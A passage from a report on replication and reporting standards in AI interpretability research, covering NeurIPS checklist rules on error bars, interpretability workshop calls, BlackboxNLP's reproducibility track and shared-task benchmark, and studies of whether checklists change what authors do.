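The proposed solution is a platform where anyone could post a result, challenge part of a paper or continue an unfinished experiment, and get credit for small contributions. It would also record which claims depend on which others, and warn people who follow a claim if one of its assumptions turned out to be false. The platform has no users yet, and the team plans to test the idea, possibly through surveys and workshops. Some researchers already discuss one another's work on public forums, but this doesn't show that they would maintain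 a database of replications.

### Replication as a job

Second Look Research organises people to repeat published AI safety studies, including mechanistic work. It ran a fellowship for this in summer 2026 and found that writing up a replication can take longer than the engineering. Some of its work repeats earlier experiments on newer models. One set of these experiments tests whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. This is useful for AI safety, but it doesn't test a claim about the model's internal components.

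*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* describes a plan for a team with similar aims. The team would go beyond rerunning the original authors' code by first rebuilding each experiment from the paper's description, then looking for problems such as a badly implemented baseline or an effect that appears in only one model. If a replication failed, the team would contact the original authors, since the team itself might have made a mistake.

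The plan's author expects most replications to find that "everything works", with at most two very minor issues. Even many results from such a team would not give a failure rate for the field, because the plan favours papers that are influential, that other research depends on or that seem unlikely to replicate. Choosing papers that seem unlikely to replicate would tend to raise the team's failure rate, and the other two criteria might lower it.

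One reader objected that important findings attract scrutiny anyway. Several outsiders tested Anthropic's introspection claim without a dedicated organisation, which fits this view. The plan's author replied that other researchers may already have built on a finding by the time it attracts that much attention. Another reader suggested that AI companies replicate useful safety research internally. The author doubted this, and pointed out that outsiders can't learn from checks that companies keep private.

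### Is there a rise?

Most of the cases above date from 2025 and 2026, but this is weak evidence that researchers now publish a larger share of their failures. The field has grown, and researchers were publishing failures and critiques well before 2023. Nobody can tell whether the share has risen without knowing how many projects failed each year.

Researchers outside well-known groups also seem able to publish failures. Kendiukhov wrote the study of 141 hypotheses alone, and one person wrote the post about the failed replication on the large Llama model. Fame may matter more for whether anyone acts on a failure, as Potts believes it did for sparse autoencoders.

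A count of conference papers could show whether negative results and replications have become more common, but the sample would need to be large. If the share of papers with a mainly negative finding rose from 3% to 6%, researchers would need about 750 papers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Moshkovitz and colleagues had 244 from one period and 370 from the other. Researchers would also have to read past the abstracts, because a replication can be the first experiment in a paper about something else. The count would still miss negative results published only on forums.

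## Did conference and workshop rules change?

Interpretability workshops changed their rules more than the main machine-learning conferences did. None of the main conferences appears to have a rule specific to interpretability. NeurIPS has asked authors about error bars since 2021 but still accepts "No" as an answer. The clearest change came in 2026, when BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on how language models work, opened a track for repeating published results and encouraged authors to include random controls. It is too early to tell whether the track will affect ordinary papers. Studies of older checklists rely heavily on what authors said about their own work.

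### The error-bar question at NeurIPS

NeurIPS introduced its paper checklist in 2021. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add a short justification. Reviewers treat the answers as one factor in their assessment.

NeurIPS originally asked only whether authors had reported error bars, for example across several runs with different random starting points. By 2025, the question had changed to the version Trott answered, about error bars that are "suitably and correctly defined", and NeurIPS kept that wording in 2026. Under the 2026 guidelines, authors should state what varied between measurements, how they calculated the error bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors still choose which source of variation to measure, so they can follow every guideline without measuring the largest source.

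NeurIPS has accepted "no" as a checklist answer from the start. In 2021, it gave missing error bars as an example of a justified "no", because calculating them might take too much computing. The example remained in 2022 and appears almost word for word in the 2026 checklist that Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) completed for *Retrieval is Enough*. The 2026 guidelines include a warning that reviewers will not look kindly on a "no" to the questions about whether the claims are accurate and whether readers could reproduce the results, but there is no such warning for error bars.

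Authors use this freedom in different ways. In 2024, *Stochastic Amortization* answered "No" and gave the standard reason, that error bars would take too much computing. Balasubramanian and Feizi also answered "No", but explained that all the error bars are much smaller than the effects and that all the effects are statistically significant. Readers need the error bars to check these claims about the results.

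One of the paper's tests, for example, measured how well methods detected whether a text was about a given concept. The paper's method had a detection score 0.10 higher than a rival's on the hardest cases, which were texts on a related topic that avoid the concept itself. There were only two to eight of these texts for each of ten concepts, or at most 80 in total. The difference may well be statistically significant, but with so few texts the significance calculation would have been worth including.

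The first question on the checklist concerns overclaiming. Authors must confirm that the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Under the guidelines, claims should also reflect how far the results are likely to generalise. Balasubramanian and Feizi's full justification is "Yes, accurate", which may be correct but gives a reviewer nothing to check.

None of the 16 questions in the 2026 version is about whether authors compared their method with a simple baseline or ran a random control. Baselines come up only in the advice on sharing code. Authors have to describe participants' instructions and pay if they ran a user study, but they don't have to explain why they ran none if they claim their work helps users. The closest thing to a question about negative results is a guideline on computing resources, under which authors should disclose whether the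 project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed experiments that they left out. An author could comply by writing "about twice as much" without saying what had failed.

### ICML, ICLR and the ACL conferences

ICML based its 2024 paper guidelines on the 2022 NeurIPS checklist. It told authors to check their papers against the guidelines and reviewers to consider them. It also told reviewers in 2024 to reward rather than punish authors for being open about limitations. ICLR encourages but doesn't require a short reproducibility statement. It also recommends that its workshops have a track for very short papers, which can present a new analysis of a published paper.

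In February 2024, ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main computational linguistics conferences, moved its own checklist from a separate PDF into the submission form. This may have made the answers easier to collect, but it didn't set a higher standard.

In computational linguistics, ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* for 2021 already asked for summary statistics, such as the mean, variance or error bars, for results from several experiments. The more general *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist*, which Joelle Pineau hosted at McGill University, also asked for an average and a measure of variation.

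These rules understandably don't mention interpretability. The 370 papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' later set make up about 3.6% of the papers the three main conferences accepted in those editions, and a question about random-weights controls would be irrelevant to nearly all the others. General rules can cover error bars because most experimental papers need them, but only people who know a subfield can specify which control would expose a false finding there.

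NeurIPS made a more substantial change in 2026 to its separate track for evaluations and datasets. It asked authors to state what kind of contribution they were making, and gave reviewers different advice for each kind. One category covers replications, audits and stress tests of existing evaluations. NeurIPS tells reviewers to value a negative result here if it is "deep and carefully controlled", and lets them treat the discovery of a flaw in an existing method as original work. For papers that propose a metric, reviewers should assess whether the statistics are sound. For user studies, they should assess the design and confirm that participants were paid fairly.

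The track also has firmer rules on code. Authors who submit an evaluation tool must normally release its code, or reviewers should reject the paper. Other authors can withhold their code if they explain why, but they risk rejection if reviewers can't assess the claims without it.

These rules suit some of the interpretability research that critics wanted to see. Heap and colleagues' finding that description scores barely differ between trained and random networks would fit the category for audits and stress tests. But a team with a new type of sparse autoencoder would normally submit to the main track, where these instructions don't apply. NeurIPS announced its decisions for the 2026 track on 24 September, so nobody has had time to study the rules' effects.

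### What the interpretability workshops ask for

Two workshop series have published calls for papers that can be compared over time. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took place at ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026. In *Mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at ICML 2024*, Neel Nanda, one of its organisers, described the first edition as the field's first academic workshop. The workshop is non-archival, so authors can present a paper there and still publish it elsewhere. BlackboxNLP is older and publishes formal proceedings. Its ninth edition is due in October 2026.

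The table covers the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's 2024 call and two later notices to its mailing list, *Reminder* (2025) and *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). It also covers BlackboxNLP's *Last Call for Papers* (2023), its 2024 call, and its *Call for Papers* for both 2025 and 2026. A dash means that the organisers did not mention the practice in their list of topics or their advice to authors.

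| Workshop | Baselines | Controls | Uncertainty | Negative results | Code or replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability, ICML 2024 | Fair comparison with probes or finetuning | How to avoid spurious explanations | – | "Rigorous negative results" welcome | Software, models and datasets welcome |
| Mechanistic Interpretability, NeurIPS 2025 (notice) | – | – | – | Critiques and inconclusive work welcome | Replications welcome, code strongly encouraged, reproducibility assessed |
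| Mechanistic Interpretability, ICML 2026 (notice) | – | – | – | – | Tools welcome |
| BlackboxNLP 2023 | – | How to know an analysis is valid | – | – | Open-source tools welcome |
| BlackboxNLP 2024 | – | How to know an analysis is valid | – | – | Open-source tools welcome |
| BlackboxNLP 2025 | – | How to know an explanation is faithful | – | – | Open-source tools welcome |
| BlackboxNLP 2026 | – | Random baselines, in the special track | Statistical tests and effect sizes, in the special track | – | Special track for reproducing results |

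The two notices are short emails that refer authors to a fuller call, so the dashes in their rows are weak evidence. The 2026 row doesn't show that the organisers lost interest in baselines or negative results.

The 2024 call shows that some organisers wanted strong baselines before the disappointing sparse-autoencoder results of 2025. They asked where mechanistic methods add value over linear probes or finetuning, and whether anyone could find a case where these methods win a "fair fight". Submissions opened in May 2024, about eight months before Wu and colleagues posted *AxBench*, which made such comparisons.

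However, the review criteria that year were originality and novelty, technical strength, and relevance to the workshop. Even a careful and useful replication is unlikely to score well on originality and novelty. The prizes were more encouraging. Of the five papers that won prizes or honourable mentions, one tested whether circuits meet the standards people claim for them, one examined problems with causal interventions, and one was the chess study that compared sparse autoencoders on trained and random models.

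The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited any submission that argued convincingly that it advanced the field. In a reminder that August, the organisers said they wanted replications and critiques, among other types of work. They also wrote that "Papers will be evaluated for reproducibility" and that they would not accept papers that played down or left out significant limitations. The rule on limitations has the strictest wording in any of the seven documents, because it makes honesty about limitations a condition of acceptance. But reviewers can enforce it only if they spot a limitation that the authors have left out, and there appears to be no published count of papers rejected for this reason.

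Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* sets out a programme for the 2026 edition planned around a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. Broadly, pragmatic researchers judge a method by whether it helps with a real task, such as finding a hidden fault in a model, while ambitious researchers want a full account of how a network works, even if it has no immediate use.

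Prompting or a linear probe is a natural baseline for a pragmatic paper, but not for a paper explaining how GPT-2 picks a name. Organisers who want both kinds of paper therefore can't easily require the same baseline for every submission.

### BlackboxNLP's special track

For three years, BlackboxNLP's organisers included the validity of methods in their list of suggested topics, but this did not require researchers writing on other topics to do more to validate their explanations.

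In 2026, the organisers added a special track for papers of up to six pages that reproduce established results. They encourage authors to use controls such as random baselines, report effect sizes, and test whether a finding holds for other datasets and models. To explain why, they cite evidence that popular methods produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks, and "interpretability illusions" in work on BERT and GPT-2. Méloux and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues, and others had already raised the same problems.

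The organisers also acknowledge that such incremental work is usually hard to publish. Lan and colleagues make the same complaint in their proposal for a new platform. The special track partly addresses this by giving replications peer review and a place at an established workshop, but it doesn't record which later claims depend on a result that failed.

The track's organisers encourage controls but don't require them, and their advice applies only to that special track. An ordinary eight-page paper about a new circuit can still leave out the random control. Effect sizes are also only part of what critics asked for, because they don't replace error bars.

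BlackboxNLP set a deadline of 30 July 2026 for its Reproducibility Challenge and planned to notify authors on 8 September. The workshop takes place in Budapest at the end of October. The number of papers in the track and the share that confirm the original results will be the first evidence of how researchers have responded.

### A shared test with hidden data

The year before, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* had instead invited teams to submit methods for finding circuits or for finding where a model represents a particular variable. The organisers scored the submissions themselves, using the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and others had introduced in *MIB* (2025).

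Teams in the circuit track developed their methods on public data, then uploaded circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of a model's connections. The organisers ran these circuits on a private test set. For the task where a model must choose between "Mary" and "John", the private sentences used names and objects not found in the public data.

Hiding the test data makes it harder to get a good score by luck. A researcher with access to the test set can try 100 versions of a method and publish the best one. In the shared task, teams could make only two submissions a week, or about 22 between the announcement and the deadline.

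For each circuit, the organisers calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

where the score is the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. They then plotted faithfulness against circuit size. One measure was the area between this curve and 1, so a lower figure means a closer match with the model. The other was the area under the curve, which gives credit for circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the full model.

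*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Four teams submitted ten methods across the two tracks. The table gives the mismatch with the full model for two of the new circuit methods, an older method and a random baseline.

| Method | GPT-2 small, choosing names | Qwen-2.5, choosing names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, multiple choice |
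|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Older method (integrated gradients on activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| New: average of several methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | not submitted |
| New: stable connections only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

Readers can compare every new method with a random baseline and with earlier methods on the same data. Authors often leave out these comparisons when they design their own evaluations. The comparisons show that the older method had already solved most of the problem of choosing names, which left little room for improvement. The last method did well on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama it scored 0.45, much worse than the older method's 0.13. Another new method, which follows whole paths through a network, scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen for the same task.

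Teams could still choose which models and tasks to enter, and many did not submit results for all of them. The averaging method has results for only three of the 11 model-task combinations in the circuit track. Arad and colleagues point out that teams may have lacked the memory or computing time to finish before the deadline, so a missing result doesn't necessarily mean that a team hid a bad one.

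The published tables contain no error bars. The private set for the multiple-choice task has only 50 questions, so the difference between 0.04 and 0.05 on Qwen may be due to chance. A shared benchmark can supply baselines and random controls automatically, but readers can't interpret small differences unless the organisers also report uncertainty.

A good benchmark may also give researchers a practical reason to check stability. The new method in the last row resampled the training data and removed connections whose estimated effect switched between positive and negative. Arad and colleagues suggest that this made the circuits behave more like the full model. Méloux and colleagues recommend similar resampling so that readers can judge how far to trust a circuit, but here it may also have improved the benchmark score.

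The shared task had little direct influence because only four teams took part, whereas the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop alone accepted 93 papers. The leaderboard remains open, so the benchmark could gain influence if reviewers start to expect new circuit methods to appear on it.

### Do checklists change what authors do?

The best-known early study, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021), covers NeurIPS 2019, before the current checklist. It reported that nearly 75% of accepted papers came with code, up from less than half the year before. But the conference introduced a code policy and an early checklist at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the increase was due to the checklist.

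On the checklist, 36% of submissions marked error bars as not applicable, which is hard to believe when the great majority of papers contained experiments. Only about a third of reviewers said the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a paper.

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklist responses from computational linguistics conferences. They found signs that, after conferences introduced the checklist, authors reported more about their summary statistics, hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) and use of computing power. Submissions with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted.

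That last finding could mean that reviewers reward good reporting, or that stronger teams do more of everything, including reporting. It also means that authors might expect answering "yes" to help their paper. Nobody verified all 10,405 responses against the papers. There are also no responses from before the checklist was introduced, so the earlier figures have to come from another source.

Suppose, for example, that someone reads 100 papers from the year before a checklist was introduced and finds proper error bars in 30. The next year, authors fill in the checklist for 100 similar papers, and for 45 of them they say that they report error bars. This looks like a rise of 15 percentage points. But if only 30 of the new papers have proper error bars, and authors answered "yes" for the other 15 because one minor chart shows a standard deviation, the share of papers with proper error bars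 hasn't changed.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model that compared NeurIPS authors' checklist answers with their papers before submission. Authors volunteered 234 papers. In a survey, over 70% of authors found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. But volunteers are probably more conscientious than average, and the survey recorded only what they planned to do. The study also found that authors could improve the assistant's assessment with made-up justifications.

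None of these studies separates interpretability papers from other papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues' comparison can't show whether the NeurIPS checklist changed interpretability papers, because it includes none from before the checklist was introduced.

Much of the material for a better study is already public, because NeurIPS publishes the completed checklist with each accepted paper. Someone could collect the answers from the 126 NeurIPS 2024 papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample and from a matching set for 2025, then check which papers state what their error bars cover. This would measure both how common that practice is and how accurate the checklist answers are.

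Comparing NeurIPS with ICLR, which relies on a voluntary statement, could understate the checklist's effect, because authors often send a paper rejected by one conference to the other. If a team adds error bars for NeurIPS and keeps them for ICLR, the two conferences will look alike even though the checklist worked.

### Which rules could be a response to the critics?

Most of the general rules are too old to be a response to the interpretability critiques of 2023 to 2025. NeurIPS and ACL were already asking about error bars in 2021, and ICML based its 2024 guidelines on a checklist from 2022. These rules came from a wider concern about reproducibility in machine learning.

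Some of the workshop rules also predate the papers that might seem to have prompted them. BlackboxNLP 2023 invited papers on how to know that an analysis is valid, and submissions closed on 1 September, more than two months before Makelov and colleagues posted their warning about activation patching. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop asked about baselines in 2024, so the 2025 results on sparse autoencoders can't have been the reason, though earlier criticism could have been.

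BlackboxNLP's special track is the rule change most likely to have come from critics, because the organisers cite the critiques as their reason. But some of the critics are also organisers. Yonatan Belinkov, who helps organise BlackboxNLP, recommended comparing probes with random features in his 2021 review. Nanda co-wrote the 2023 paper on patching and helped organise the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. A new rule may therefore exist because critics persuaded the field, or because people who had held these views for years could now write the rules.

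Several more specific proposals have no known adopter. They include Lin and Liu's proposal on causal assumptions, Méloux and colleagues' proposal on resampling circuits, and the reporting checklists from van der Ben and colleagues and from *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. None of these appears among the 16 questions in the 2026 NeurIPS checklist, although some are probably too recent for that year's rules.

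Lin and Liu's proposal would need the smallest change. NeurIPS already advises authors to point out strong assumptions when discussing limitations and to consider what happens if those assumptions fail. Its examples are statistical, such as whether observations are independent. Without adding a seventeenth question, the organisers could add one from interpretability, such as the assumption that a patch doesn't activate a dormant route through the model.
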